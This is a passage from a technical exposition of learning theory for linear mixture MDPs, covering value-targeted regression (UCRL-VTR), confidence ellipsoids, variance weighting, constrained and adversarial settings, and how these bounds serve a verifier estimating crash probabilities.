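LSVI-UCB needs a covering argument because it fits each new value function to all past data, including the next states that helped produce that function. In a linear mixture MDP, the unknown vector θ is the same for every target, so each transition can keep the target it had when it occurred. Ayoub and colleagues built their algorithm UCRL-VTR on this fact. UCRL (upper-confidence reinforcement learning) is an older method of planning over a set of models, and VTR stands for value-targeted regression.

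### From observed values to a set of weights

For any function V, the mean at the next state is

[PV](s,a) = Σ_{s'} Σᵢ θᵢPᵢ(s'|s,a)V(s') = Σᵢ θᵢ[PᵢV](s,a) = θ·φ_V(s,a).

The vector φ_V(s,a) of base-model means is therefore a known regressor, and V(s') is a noisy observation of θ·φ_V(s,a). Before each episode, UCRL-VTR computes a value function for every step. When the agent takes action a in state s at step h and lands in s', the algorithm uses the value function V for step h + 1 as follows:

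1. It computes x = φ_V(s,a) from the base models.
2. It records the target y = V(s').
3. It adds xxᵀ to the Gram matrix Λ and yx to a running sum b.

After the episode, the new estimate is θ̂ = Λ⁻¹b. For the two-step crash probability in the running example, x is (0.0532, 0.2288), the two numbers the learner had to estimate in the linear MDP.

The value functions depend only on data from earlier episodes. The algorithm fixes V and x before the environment draws s', so the noise y − θ·x has mean zero given the past. Zhang and Sinclair point out that the regression is valid for any V that depends only on earlier observations. The self-normalised bound of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues therefore applies, with R = H/2 because V lies between 0 and H, and S₀ = B, the known bound on the length of θ. It confines θ to an ellipsoid around θ̂ whose radius β grows like H√d, up to logarithms, compared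 with dH for LSVI-UCB.

If the kernel is the same at every step, as Ayoub and colleagues assume, a single regression can use data from all H steps. Otherwise, each step has its own θ and needs its own regression.

The method also works for families of models that are not linear in their parameters, such as simulators of a robot with unknown friction. The algorithm then picks the model P̂ with the smallest total squared error on the past targets, and keeps every model P' in the family for which

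Σ ([P'V](s,a) − [P̂V](s,a))² ≤ β,

where the sum runs over past transitions, each with its own V. For a linear mixture this set is an ellipsoid. For other families the regret depends on the eluder dimension, roughly the length of the longest sequence of questions in which the earlier answers never settle the next one. For a mixture of d models it is about d.

### Planning over whole kernels

Each θ in the ellipsoid assigns a number Σᵢ θᵢPᵢ(s'|s,a) to every state, action and next state, including state-action pairs the agent has never visited, so the ellipsoid is a confidence set over whole transition models. For some θ, a few of these numbers are negative, a problem discussed in a later section.

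UCRL-VTR selects the θ in the set with the highest optimal value, then follows the corresponding optimal policy for an episode. Ayoub and colleagues concede that this search is computationally intractable in general. In their experiments, they relax it by letting θ differ between state-action pairs and steps. The largest value of θ·φ_V(s,a) over the ellipsoid is then θ̂·φ_V(s,a) + β√(φ_VᵀΛ⁻¹φ_V), so planning becomes value iteration with a bonus, as in LSVI-UCB.

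A verifier can use the same relaxation with the sign reversed. The resulting bound is valid but can be loose, because it ignores the fact that all pairs share one θ. Suppose the system passes through two pairs in turn. The base models give crash probabilities of 0.01 and 0.20 at the first pair, and 0.20 and 0.01 at the second. If both pairs share one set of non-negative weights that sum to one, the largest probability of a crash at either point is 0.208, but it rises to 0.36 if each pair may have its own weights.

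The learner needs the means [PᵢV](s,a) for both regression and planning. If the state space is small and finite, it can compute them as ordinary sums. Otherwise it needs an integration oracle, a routine that returns the mean of any given V under any base model. Zhou and colleagues also allow a sampling oracle, which only draws next states from the base models, as a simulator does. Sampling adds error to the means, and with H = 10, the learner may need 2,500 draws from a base model to reduce the standard error of a single mean to 0.1. Because these errors are in the regressors, they can bias the estimate of θ, whereas noise in the targets averages out.

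Planning takes less computation in a linear MDP, where Q(s,a) depends only on φ(s,a), a weight vector and a matrix, so the agent can evaluate it at any state it meets. In a linear mixture MDP, Q(s,a) depends on the next step's V at every state that some base model can reach from (s,a), and each of those values depends on further expected values. The computation needed for planning can therefore depend on the number of states, even though the number of unknown weights does not.

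Ayoub and colleagues' abstract gives a regret bound of order d√(H³T), where T = HK is the total number of steps in K episodes. Their corollary for mixtures gives d√(H³K), which is smaller by a factor of √H, but later papers quote the larger rate. They also prove a lower bound of order √(HdT) and suggest that also predicting future observations well would do little to improve the learner's worst-case regret. A verifier may benefit much more from such predictions.

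### Directions that the value functions leave open

The ellipsoid contains the true θ with the stated probability whatever the data are like, but its width depends on the value functions. Written out, the condition on θ is

Σ ((θ − θ̂)·x)² + λ‖θ − θ̂‖² ≤ β²,

where the sum runs over the regressors x = φ_V(s,a) in the data. If two weight vectors predict the same mean for every V used so far, no amount of such data can separate them, and only the penalty λ limits how far apart they can be.

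Suppose the reward in the running example is 1 for reaching G, and the agent visits the pair only at a step where V(G) = 1, V(C) = 0 and V(N) = 11/30 (about 0.367). The mean of V at the next state is then 0.90 × 11/30 + 0.09 = 0.42 under P₁ and 0.60 × 11/30 + 0.20 = 0.42 under P₂. The regressor is therefore (0.42, 0.42) at every visit, so the targets depend on the weights only through θ₁ + θ₂, which the learner already knew was one.

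With λ = 1, δ = 0.05 and B = 1, the ellipsoid after 10,000 visits extends 0.05 from its centre in the direction of (1, 1) and 2.9 in the direction of (1, −1). It contains every mixture from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so the crash probability may be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.20. The ridge penalty is smaller for shorter vectors, so the estimate θ̂ is close to (0.5, 0.5). This estimate implies a crash probability of 0.105, more than twice the true 0.048. More visits do not narrow the range of possible crash probabilities. After a million, the extent in the direction of (1, −1) rises to 3.2 because β grows with the determinant of Λ.

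The agent is no worse off here, because every mixture predicts the same chance of reaching the goal from this state-action pair. A verifier who wants the probability of a crash gets a correct bound of 0.20, but the base models already implied that bound.

Exact cancellation requires a coincidence, and an agent that visits the pair at several steps will use several value functions. Near-cancellation also increases the number of visits needed to estimate θ₂. The table gives the number of visits after which two standard errors of θ₂ equal 0.1, if the learner knows the weights sum to one and uses a single target function. An error of 0.1 in θ₂ changes the crash probability by 0.019.

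| Target function | Values at N, G, C | Mean under P₁ | Mean under P₂ | Visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash at the next step | 0, 0, 1 | 0.010 | 0.200 | 500 |
| Goal at the next step | 0, 1, 0 | 0.090 | 0.200 | 3,300 |
| Goal, with four more steps to go from N | 0.351, 1, 0 | 0.406 | 0.411 | 960,000 |
| Goal, with V(N) = 11/30 | 0.367, 1, 0 | 0.420 | 0.420 | never enough |

The value 0.351 is the probability of reaching G within four steps when the true row applies each time the system is in N. It arises without any special choice of numbers, but learning from it takes almost 2,000 times as long as learning from the crash indicator.

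One step in the appendix by Ayoub and colleagues would rule out such cases, but it has a gap. They argue that a model's predicted means determine the model, since V could be the indicator of any event on which two models disagree. However, they have just restricted V to the optimal value functions of models in the family, which need not include any such indicator. The regret bound still holds because it requires only that the true model stay in the set, but a verifier cannot infer from this step that the set will shrink to a single kernel.

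### Good policies from poor models

In his master's thesis, *Towards Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Ayoub (2021) argues that value targets let the learner avoid modelling parts of the dynamics that don't matter for the task, and that predicting one number is easier than predicting a distribution over complicated states. He also worries that early value functions are based on poor knowledge, so a model fitted to them might never become good enough, and that the method discards the identity of the next state. He credits Farahmand (2018) with using value estimates to fit models to a fixed batch of data. MuZero, a program that learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, independently used value targets to train its model, but without optimistic planning.

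To separate the effects of model estimation and exploration, Ayoub and colleagues compared algorithms in small tabular MDPs. The algorithms estimate the model from either value targets or the observed frequencies of next states. They explore either through optimism or through ε-greedy choice, which means acting on the current estimate but picking a random action with a small probability ε. The researchers averaged the results over 10 runs for the optimistic algorithms and 30 for the ε-greedy ones.

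The experiments measured regret and model error. The model error is a sum over visited state-action pairs. Each pair contributes the average absolute error in its next-state probabilities, weighted by how often each next state occurred. So if the agent stops visiting a pair early, only the transitions it observed from that pair count toward the error.

The first environment, RiverSwim, is a chain of three, four or five states. Swimming left always works and leads to a small reward. Swimming right, against the current, usually leaves the agent where it is, but the far end has a large reward. Episodes last four times as many steps as there are states, and the best policy earns between 5.6 and 5.72 per episode. UCRL-VTR had lower regret than the optimistic algorithm based on frequencies, and 100,000 episodes were barely enough for the other algorithms to learn a good policy. Value targets with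 ε-greedy exploration did much worse and also produced a poor model. UCRL-VTR's model error was small, but the paper calls this "an accidental feature of this environment".

They designed WideTree to test that suspicion. The agent makes one choice that matters, between states s₂ and s₃, and then moves to one of many terminal states. Every route through s₃ gives a reward of 1, and every route through s₂ gives 0. UCRL-VTR found the right choice quickly and had low regret, but its model was as inaccurate as that of the ε-greedy agent with value targets, and their error curves coincide. The frequency-based optimistic algorithm took longer because it kept exploring the second layer.

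The terminal states below s₃ all have the same value, so the targets carry no information about which of them the agent reached. The same problem arose in the crash example, but here it does not depend on a numerical coincidence. If one of those terminal states were a crash that the reward does not penalise, UCRL-VTR would perform just as well, but its confidence set would barely constrain the probability of that crash.

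A third variant computes one bonus from value targets and another from next-state frequencies, and uses the smaller one at each state-action pair. On RiverSwim, its regret was almost identical to that of UCRL-VTR, and it nearly always chose the value-targeted bonus. The proposed explanation is that confidence intervals shrink faster when the learner concentrates on rewarding transitions. For a verifier, the frequency-based bonus could well be preferable, depending on the property being verified. The experiments are too small to rank the methods in general, but WideTree shows that a learner can have low regret without an accurate model.

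### Weighting observations by their variance

UCRL-VTR gives every observation the same weight, although V(s') is much noisier at some state-action pairs than at others. In UCRL-VTR+, Zhou and colleagues divide each squared error by an upper estimate of the variance of V(s'), so that more precise observations count for more. The variance is [PV²] − [PV]². In a linear mixture, [PV²](s,a) equals θ·φ_{V²}(s,a), which is also linear in θ, so another regression with V(s')² as its target can estimate [PV²].

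The gain comes from the law of total variance. For a fixed policy with deterministic rewards, the variance of the total reward in an episode equals the expected sum, over the H steps, of the variances of V at the next state. The total reward lies between 0 and H, so its variance is at most H²/4. The average variance per step is therefore at most H/4, compared with H²/4 when each step is bounded separately. This reduces the regret bound by a factor of √H, to order dH√T, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

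The match has conditions. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Variance-Aware Confidence Sets for Linear Bandits and Linear Mixture MDP*, state the bound in full, with the total reward scaled to at most one, as

√(d²H + dH²)·√K + d²H² + d³H.

It is near-optimal if K is large and H is not much larger than d.

Weighting alone cannot resolve the ambiguity in the crash example, because it changes each regressor's length but not its direction. The extra regression on squared values can resolve it. At V(N) = 11/30 the squared values are 0.134, 1 and 0, and their mean is 0.211 under P₁ and 0.281 under P₂. By the table's measure, about 6,300 visits would determine θ₂ to within 0.1. Zhou and colleagues use this regression only to estimate variances, but it also yields a confidence ellipsoid for the same θ. A verifier could intersect the two ellipsoids if she splits the failure probability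 between them. But squaring does not help in WideTree, because states with equal values also have equal squared values.

Without noise, d observations in general position determine θ exactly. Zhou and colleagues' confidence radius is of order σ√d + R, so it is still of order R when σ is zero. Zhang and colleagues give a one-dimensional example with regressors of length 1/√K in which the R term keeps Zhou and colleagues' regret bound at √K, while their own bound is of order √(Kσ² + 1).

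The confidence set can also be built by elimination instead of least squares. For linear bandits, which are decision problems with a single step, the method uses a fine grid of directions in the parameter space. It keeps a candidate θ only if, for every direction in the grid, its prediction errors, weighted by the regressors' components in that direction, sum to no more than noise would plausibly produce. It repeats this test with the components capped at a series of levels, so that a few large regressors don't mask the evidence from many small ones. For linear mixture MDPs, the method also estimates higher moments of V, which are linear in θ as well.

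With the total reward scaled to at most one and the same kernel at every step, their regret is of order d^4.5 √K + d⁵ and depends on H only logarithmically. For d = 10, the leading term is smaller than that of UCRL-VTR+ once episodes last longer than about 10,000 steps, ignoring logarithms and the fact that UCRL-VTR+ allows the kernel to change between steps. They acknowledge that their algorithm is not computationally efficient. Even for d = 2 and K = 1,000, the grid for the bandit version has on the order of 10¹⁸ points. *Computationally Efficient Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (Zhou and Gu, 2022) returns to weighted least squares, with weights that also reflect how poorly the data cover each regressor, and achieves a rate of d√K + d² with an efficient algorithm.

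### Old data from a similar environment

With transitions that someone else has already collected, the learner can choose regression targets purely for what they reveal about θ, whereas an exploring agent's targets are value functions that also have to guide its exploration.

Zhang and Sinclair study a learner with old data from an environment that has the same base models but whose weights may differ from the true θ by a distance of up to Δ. The learner must know Δ. Their algorithm builds one ellipsoid from the new data alone and another from all the data, with the second one's radius enlarged to allow for the shift. It then plans over their intersection. If the old data are misleading or uninformative, the first ellipsoid still gives the usual guarantee. The regret bound is the smaller of the bounds with and without the old data.

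The enlargement is severe when coverage is uneven. Let G be the sum of xxᵀ over the old data, and let λ_max and λ_min denote the largest and smallest eigenvalues. In the direction that the old data cover worst, the shift adds Δ·λ_max(G)/λ_min(λI + G) to the half-width of the second ellipsoid. In the crash example with regressors (0.42, 0.42), the numerator grows in proportion to the number of visits while the denominator stays at λ, so each further visit of the same kind weakens the guarantee in the direction that matters for crashes.

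The choice of target functions can determine whether old data are useful at all. In a tabular MDP, setting V = 1 everywhere makes every target equal one, so G lacks full rank no matter which policy collected the data. One remedy is to fix a list of L probe functions whose regressors together span all d directions, and to use a combination of the probes with random signs as the target for each old transition. If the old policy visits every state-action pair at every step with probability at least p₀, then with high probability the smallest eigenvalue of G grows in proportion to the amount of data. A simpler rule also works for tabular MDPs. It uses the indicator of the next state that the learner has used least often for that state-action pair as the target.

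Such probes exist only if the base models differ enough. If two of them are identical at every state-action pair, no function V can separate their weights, and no property of the mixture depends on how the weight is split between them. In the running example, one state-action pair is enough because the goal and crash indicators give the regressors (0.09, 0.20) and (0.01, 0.20), which are linearly independent.

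Offline reinforcement learning usually relies on pessimistic value functions, which give low values to poorly covered actions. Zhang and Sinclair argue against them here because the best policies in the two environments may differ, and a target tied to the old optimum may be uninformative about the new one. In simulations with 5 states, 10 actions and a horizon of 3, their algorithm did significantly better than learning from new data alone when the shift was small, and no worse when it was large.

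### Learning under a constraint

In a constrained MDP, the agent maximises its reward while keeping the expected total of another quantity g, such as the number of steps spent in safe states, at or above a threshold b. *Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Algorithm for Learning Linear Mixture CMDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) studies this problem when the base models and g are known and the reward function can change arbitrarily between episodes. The algorithm runs two variance-weighted regressions on the same transitions, one targeting the value functions of the reward and the other those of g. A multiplier increases the weight on the constraint whenever the estimated expected total of g falls below b.

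Both regressions estimate the same θ, but the algorithm keeps the estimates separate. In the crash example, a constraint on crashes would supply the regressor (0.01, 0.20), which the goal's value function does not provide. Specifying the safety property in advance therefore makes the data informative about it without requiring more transitions.

The regret and the total constraint violation are both of order d√(H³K), provided that d is at least of order H^3.5/γ², where γ is the margin by which some policy satisfies the constraint. Yu and colleagues cite an earlier algorithm for linear MDPs with changing rewards, whose bounds grow like K^¾. The difference is partly due to the covering argument. Both algorithms have to mix their policies with uniformly random choice to keep the multiplier under control. In a linear MDP, each mixing step enlarges the class of value functions to cover, so the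 earlier algorithm can mix only rarely. A linear mixture MDP needs no covering, so the new algorithm mixes in every episode.

A bound on total violation is weaker than a safety certificate. With H = 3, γ = 1 and d = 50, and ignoring constants and logarithms, it takes about 700 million episodes to bring the average violation per episode below 0.01. Episodes that exceed the threshold can also offset episodes that fall short of it. The algorithm also adds its bonus to both the reward's value and the constraint's value, so by design it overestimates how safe its policy is. A verifier who reuses the regression has to subtract the bonus instead.

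## Parameter sets from the next states themselves

Value-targeted regression determines θ only as precisely as the value functions in the data require. Some learning problems require accurate probabilities of reaching each state, whatever the reward, so researchers working on one such problem estimate θ from the identity of the next state. They aim for low regret, but in the process they compute a bound that a verifier can use directly.

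### Losses seen only along the path

In an adversarial MDP, the environment picks a new loss function ℓ, with values between 0 and 1, for each episode, and may choose it to make learning hard. The transition kernel stays the same. Regret compares the learner's total loss with that of the best single policy in hindsight. Under full-information feedback, the learner sees the whole loss function after the episode, whereas under bandit feedback it sees only the losses of the state-action pairs it visited. In this section, S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. The papers on bandit feedback assume that each state belongs to one step of the episode, so H ≤ S.

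With full information, the learner can compute value functions and use them as regression targets. In *Near-optimal Policy Optimization Algorithms for Learning Adversarial Linear Mixture MDPs*, He, Zhou and Gu (2021) achieve regret of order dH√T this way, where T = HK. They also prove a lower bound that matches up to logarithmic factors. Neither bound depends on the number of states.

Under bandit feedback, the learner does not observe every loss, so it cannot compute these value functions. The usual remedy uses the occupancy measure q(s,a), the probability that the policy visits (s,a). A policy's expected loss is Σ q(s,a)ℓ(s,a), which is linear in q. The learner estimates the losses by dividing each observed loss by q(s,a) and setting the others to zero. This estimate is unbiased because the learner observes ℓ(s,a) with probability q(s,a).

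This division requires q, which depends on the transition probabilities along every path to the state. If the policy reaches a state with probability 0.048 but the estimated kernel gives 0.01, the loss estimate averages 4.8 times the true loss.

*Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Bandit Feedback and Unknown Transition* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2020) solved this problem for tabular MDPs by using an upper occupancy bound u(s,a). This bound is the largest probability of visiting (s,a) under any kernel in a confidence set. The estimate becomes ℓ(s,a)/(u(s,a) + γ) for visited pairs, where a small γ > 0 keeps the denominator away from zero. If the set contains the true kernel, then u ≥ q and the estimate is too low on average, which encourages the learner to explore. With u = 0.10 in the example, the estimate averages just under half the true loss.

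If the state in question is a crash, u is also the worst-case crash probability that a verifier needs.

*Improved Algorithm for Adversarial Linear Mixture MDPs with Bandit Feedback* (Li, Zhao and Zhou, 2024) extends the method to linear mixtures. It argues that value-targeted regression is not enough here because it only guarantees that the estimated kernel predicts the mean of V well. The paper calls the regression "model-free" in this sense, although the ellipsoid that Ayoub and colleagues construct also defines a set of kernels. The probability of visiting a state is the value obtained when that state has reward 1, so the loss estimates need accurate values for S different rewards and for every new policy.

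### Regressing on every next state

Let φ(s'|s,a) be the vector of the d probabilities that the base models assign to s'. Li and colleagues encode each observed transition as a one-hot vector, with a one for the state that occurred and zeros for all others. For each step, they choose the θ that minimises

Σᵢ Σ_{s'} (θ·φ(s'|sᵢ,aᵢ) − 1{s' = s'ᵢ})² + λ‖θ‖₂²,

where i runs over past transitions, s'ᵢ is the state that followed (sᵢ,aᵢ), and s' runs over all possible next states. The solution is θ̂ = Λ⁻¹b with

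Λ = λI + Σᵢ Σ_{s'} φ(s'|sᵢ,aᵢ)φ(s'|sᵢ,aᵢ)ᵀ and b = Σᵢ φ(s'ᵢ|sᵢ,aᵢ).

In the running example, the vectors for N, G and C are (0.90, 0.60), (0.09, 0.20) and (0.01, 0.20). If the system crashes, the learner adds (0.01, 0.20) to b. Whichever next state occurs, it adds the outer products of all three vectors with themselves to Λ. Their sum is the matrix with rows (0.818, 0.560) and (0.560, 0.440), which has full rank. By contrast, value-targeted regression could add the same regressor (0.42, 0.42) at every visit.

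Writing P_θ for the kernel with weights θ, the condition for the confidence ellipsoid is

Σᵢ ‖P_θ(·|sᵢ,aᵢ) − P_θ̂(·|sᵢ,aᵢ)‖₂² + λ‖θ − θ̂‖₂² ≤ β².

The confidence set contains the weights whose transition rows are close to the estimated rows at the visited pairs. If the base models' rows at those pairs are linearly independent, the ellipsoid narrows in every direction as visits accumulate. This would also work in WideTree, where value-targeted regression gained no information because the states had equal values.

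### Errors that sum to zero

Setting the radius β requires a bound on the noise. When the true row is (0.84, 0.112, 0.048) and the system moves to N, the errors for the three states are 0.16, −0.112 and −0.048. The errors sum to zero for every outcome because exactly one next state occurs and the probabilities sum to one.

The bound of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues assumes that each error has mean zero given everything before it. Suppose the learner treats the three errors as separate observations and processes N first. If the system moved to N, the indicators of G and C must be zero, so the other two errors must be −0.112 and −0.048. The bound therefore does not apply to these observations.

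*Learning Adversarial Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes with Bandit Feedback* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem by using only one next state per transition. Before the environment draws the next state, the algorithm selects an "imaginary next state", the s' with the largest φ(s'|s,a)ᵀM⁻¹φ(s'|s,a), where M is the Gram matrix of the vectors selected so far. It then regresses the indicator that this state occurred on φ(s'|s,a). Each transition produces a single error, so the standard theorem applies. Because the selected state has the greatest uncertainty, its error bound also covers every other next state.

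Formally, this is value-targeted regression with an indicator as the target, chosen for the information it gives about θ. The indicator resembles the probe functions that Zhang and Sinclair use for old data. In the running example with λ = 1, the algorithm would select N at the first 38 visits and C at the 39th. When it selects N, it records only whether the system moved to N, so the record doesn't distinguish reaching the goal from crashing.

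Li and colleagues keep all the states and bound their errors jointly. They adapt a lemma that Périvier and Goyal proved for a retail problem, in which a seller displays several products and a customer buys at most one. The proof takes a direction ξ in the parameter space and combines the errors εⱼ for the possible next states j into one number, z = Σⱼ εⱼ ξ·φⱼ. If pⱼ is the probability of state j, the variance of z is

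Σⱼ pⱼ(ξ·φⱼ)² − (Σⱼ pⱼ ξ·φⱼ)² ≤ Σⱼ (ξ·φⱼ)².

The right-hand side is exactly what the transition adds to the Gram matrix in the direction ξ. For ξ of length at most ½, this makes the exponential of the accumulated error, minus a penalty for accumulated information, a supermartingale, which means that its expected next value never exceeds its current one. Averaging over many directions ξ then gives a bound for all of them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true θ lies in the ellipsoid for every step, with

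β = (B + ¼)√λ + (2/√λ)(2 log(H/δ) + d log(4 + 4Sk/(λd))),

where k is the number of the episode. To balance the two terms, they let λ grow like d log(kS), so β is of order √(d log(kS)). The matrix Λ is at least as large as M in every direction, so at equal radius this ellipsoid lies inside that of Zhao and colleagues when both have the same centre.

The dependence is easier to handle than this proof suggests. Since exactly one state occurs, z is just ξ·φ for that state minus its mean. It is a single random number in an interval whose squared length is at most 2Σⱼ(ξ·φⱼ)². Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result on bounded random variables, then controls its exponential moments for ξ of any length, and the rest of the argument by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues carries over with R = 1/√2. Li and Tsuchiya (2026), in *Closing the Horizon Gap in Policy Optimization for Adversarial MDPs*, use a radius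 with a similar square-root form and λ = 1, which they take from Cheng, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Policy Optimization for Adversarial Linear Mixture MDPs with Unknown Transitions*:

β = B + √(2 log(H/δ) + d log(4 + 4S(k − 1)/d)).

The table compares the three radii for the running example after 10,000 visits, with δ = 0.05 and B = 1. (The papers assume that each φ(s'|s,a) has length at most one. Meeting this assumption requires dividing the base models by 1.09, which barely changes the figures.)

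| Radius | λ | β | Error bound for the crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 20.6 | 15.3 | ±0.12 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 1 | 6.3 | ±0.051 |
| Hoeffding's lemma | 1 | 4.3 | ±0.035 |

With the middle radius, the ellipsoid extends 0.24 from its centre in the direction (1, −1), compared with 2.9 after the same number of visits when the goal's value function was the only target.

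### From the ellipsoid to single probabilities

As before, the ellipsoid defines a set of kernels P_θ, which contains the true kernel with probability at least 1 − δ. For every state, action and next state simultaneously,

|θ̂·φ(s'|s,a) − P(s'|s,a)| ≤ β√(φ(s'|s,a)ᵀΛ⁻¹φ(s'|s,a)).

Li and colleagues state this bound for every kernel in the set, not only for the estimate at its centre. Two points in an ellipsoid with radius β can be 2β apart, so the right-hand side needs a factor of two for an arbitrary kernel. The factor doesn't affect the rate of their regret bound, but a verifier who compares kernels within the set should include it.

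With Cheng and colleagues' radius, the error bounds after 10,000 visits are 0.063 for N, 0.037 for G and 0.051 for C. The same data constrain pairs that the learner has never visited. If the simulators predict crash probabilities of 0 and 0.40 at a second pair, the bound there is 0.11, around a true value of 0.08.

At the visited pair itself, counting does better. The tabular confidence set of Jin, Jin and colleagues, as Li and Tsuchiya state it, places an interval around the observed frequency P̂(s'|s,a) with half-width

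2√(P̂(s'|s,a)L/n) + 14L/(3n), where L = log(SAK/δ),

after n visits. The first term shrinks for rare events, and at 95% confidence the interval for the crash probability is about ±0.024. A verifier can use both sets if she splits the failure probability between them, with counts for frequently visited pairs and the ellipsoid for the rest.

The regression has a more serious weakness when the base models spread their probability over many states. Suppose there are a million next states, P₁ is uniform on the first half and P₂ is uniform on the second. Each observed next state identifies the base model that produced it, so the share of visits that end in the second half gives θ₂ to within 0.1 with 95% confidence after fewer than 200 visits. But the squared difference between the two rows, summed over all states, is only 0.000004. With the radius of Cheng and colleagues, the ellipsoid takes about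 five billion visits to reach the same precision.

The variance bound above causes this because it drops the probabilities pⱼ, which are around one in a million here, and so greatly overstates the noise. Périvier and Goyal's original inequality accounts for the variance, but Li and colleagues simplified it to a form that does not. Value-targeted regression avoids the problem if the target is the indicator of the second half, but the learner has to choose that target.

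### The largest probability of visiting a state

To compute an upper occupancy bound, fix a policy π and a target state. Let f(s) be the largest probability of reaching the target from s. At the target's own step, f is 1 for the target and 0 for all other states. The algorithm then works backwards:

f(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) max_p Σ_{s'} p(s')f(s'),

where p runs over the plausible rows at (s,a). The value of f at the initial state is the largest probability of reaching the target, and multiplying it by π(a|target) gives u for each action there. Replacing the maximum with a minimum gives a lower occupancy bound, which can guarantee, for example, that the system reaches its goal with at least some probability.

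Suppose that the data restrict θ₂ to between 0.1 and 0.3 at each of two steps, that the weights sum to one, and that a crashed system stays crashed. From N with one step left, the largest crash probability is 0.01 + 0.19 × 0.3 = 0.067. With two steps left, the algorithm maximises 0.01 + 0.19θ₂ + 0.067 × (0.90 − 0.30θ₂). The maximum is again at θ₂ = 0.3 and gives a bound of 0.121, compared with a true probability of 0.088.

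Li and colleagues write that this procedure, which comes from the tabular paper, computes u efficiently for their set. However, the recursion chooses the worst row at each pair separately, which gives the exact maximum only if the set is rectangular, meaning that it allows every combination of rows. Cheng and colleagues point out that the ellipsoid is not rectangular, because all pairs at the same step share one θ.

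The recursion in effect uses a larger set, in which each pair has its own weights. Its result is still a valid upper bound, but it can be loose. In the earlier example of two pairs, separate weights raised the largest crash probability from 0.208 to 0.36.

Cheng and colleagues explicitly use the larger set. They turn the ellipsoid into a separate set of rows for each state-action pair, with its own choice of θ, so dynamic programming is exact for the set they use. Li and Tsuchiya do the same but keep only rows that are probability distributions. Finding the worst row is then a convex problem with d unknowns. If no θ in the ellipsoid gives a valid row at some pair, they allow every distribution at that pair. That case can arise only if the ellipsoid does not contain the true θ, since the true θ always gives a valid row.

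Separate sets also help with the other half of the algorithm by Li and colleagues, which optimises over all occupancy measures that some plausible kernel can produce. With a separate convex set for each state-action pair, the change of variables that Neu and Pike-Burke use makes this problem convex. If all pairs must share one θ, the constraints still contain the product of θ and q(s,a), and the problem is generally not convex.

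The regret bound of Li and colleagues still holds for the enlarged set, because their proof uses the error bounds for individual entries. These bounds hold even if θ is chosen from the ellipsoid separately for each row.

### The price in states

The regret bounds for linear mixtures share the term √(HSAK), which arises even when the learner knows the kernel. The other term comes from estimating the kernel. The table gives this estimation term, without logarithmic factors, and its size for d = 10, H = 10 and S = 1,000.

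| Result | Term from the unknown kernel | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, upper bound | dS²√K | 10,000,000√K |
| Li and colleagues, upper bound | d√(HS³K) | 1,000,000√K |
| Zhao and colleagues, lower bound | dH√K | 100√K |

Using all next states instead of one saves a factor of √(S/H), which is 10 here. The remaining gap to the lower bound is a factor of 10,000.

The dependence on S enters the upper bound in two places. Let ε(s'|s,a) be the error bound for a single transition probability. Li and colleagues show that the total error in the visit probabilities, added up over states and episodes, is at most

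2S Σ ε(s'|s,a) + 4βS² log(H/δ),

where the sum runs over every pair the learner visited and every possible next state s'. The factor S in front arises because each target state has its own worst-case kernel. An error in one transition can affect the probability of reaching every later state, and the proof counts it once for each of them.

The second source is the sum over s'. The learner adds all the vectors φ(s'|s,a) to the Gram matrix, so their squared widths, summed over all next states and episodes at one step, are at most of order d log(SK). Converting a sum of squares into a plain sum introduces a factor equal to the square root of the number of terms, which gives β√(dHSK) over all steps. Multiplying by S, with β of order √d, gives d√(HS³K). Zhao and colleagues instead bound every next state by the most uncertain one, which introduces a factor equal to the number of next states, not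 its square root.

A verifier with a single bad state does not need the first factor, because the error in that state's visit probability is at most the expected sum of ε along the policy's path. Averaged over the policies that the learner ran, this error is of order d√(HS/K), ignoring constants and logarithms. With the numbers above, it falls below 0.1 after about 100 million episodes, which is still far too many for most applications.

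A learner with few actions may do better to ignore the mixture. The regret bound of Jin, Jin and colleagues for tabular MDPs is HS√(AK), or about 32,000√K with 10 actions. Li and colleagues' bound is better only if A is at least d²S/H, which is 10,000 actions in this example. With the mixture, the regret from learning the kernel doesn't depend on the number of actions, because every state-action pair provides data about the same θ, but it grows with a higher power of S.

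Nobody knows how much of the dependence on S is unavoidable. Even for tabular MDPs, the best upper bound exceeds the lower bound by a factor of √S. Li and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the recursive form of the occupancy measure. Although each transition probability is linear in θ, the probability of reaching a state depends on products of these probabilities over all earlier steps.

Under full information, low regret is possible without the factor of S. *Near-Optimal Dynamic Regret for Adversarial Linear Mixture MDPs* (Li, Zhao and Zhou, 2024) compares the learner with a sequence of policies that may change over time. An earlier algorithm for this problem, based on occupancy measures, had a term of dHS√K in its regret bound. Li, Zhao and Zhou still optimise over occupancy measures but learn the kernel through value-targeted regression, which reduces that term to d√(H³K).

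### Updating the policy one state at a time

Optimising over occupancy measures requires solving a large constrained problem in every episode. Policy optimisation instead adjusts the action probabilities at each state separately. Cheng and colleagues developed the first such algorithm for linear mixtures with bandit feedback and an unknown kernel. The algorithm needs the best or worst plausible row at each state, so they require a rectangular set. Their regret is of order √(H³SAK) + d√(H³S³K), with both terms a factor of H larger than in Li and colleagues' bound.

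Li and Tsuchiya remove this factor. Earlier analyses of policy optimisation split the regret into one part per state and bound each part separately. The estimated value of an action includes all later losses, so a loss near the end of an episode counts again at every earlier step. Their algorithm works backwards through the episode with

Q(s,a) = ℓ̂(s,a) + min_p Σ_{s'} p(s')V(s'),

V(s) = −(1/η) log Σ_a π(a|s)e^{−ηQ(s,a)},

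where ℓ̂ is the loss estimate, p runs over the plausible rows and η is a learning rate. It then multiplies each action probability π(a|s) by e^{−ηQ(s,a)} and rescales the results to sum to one.

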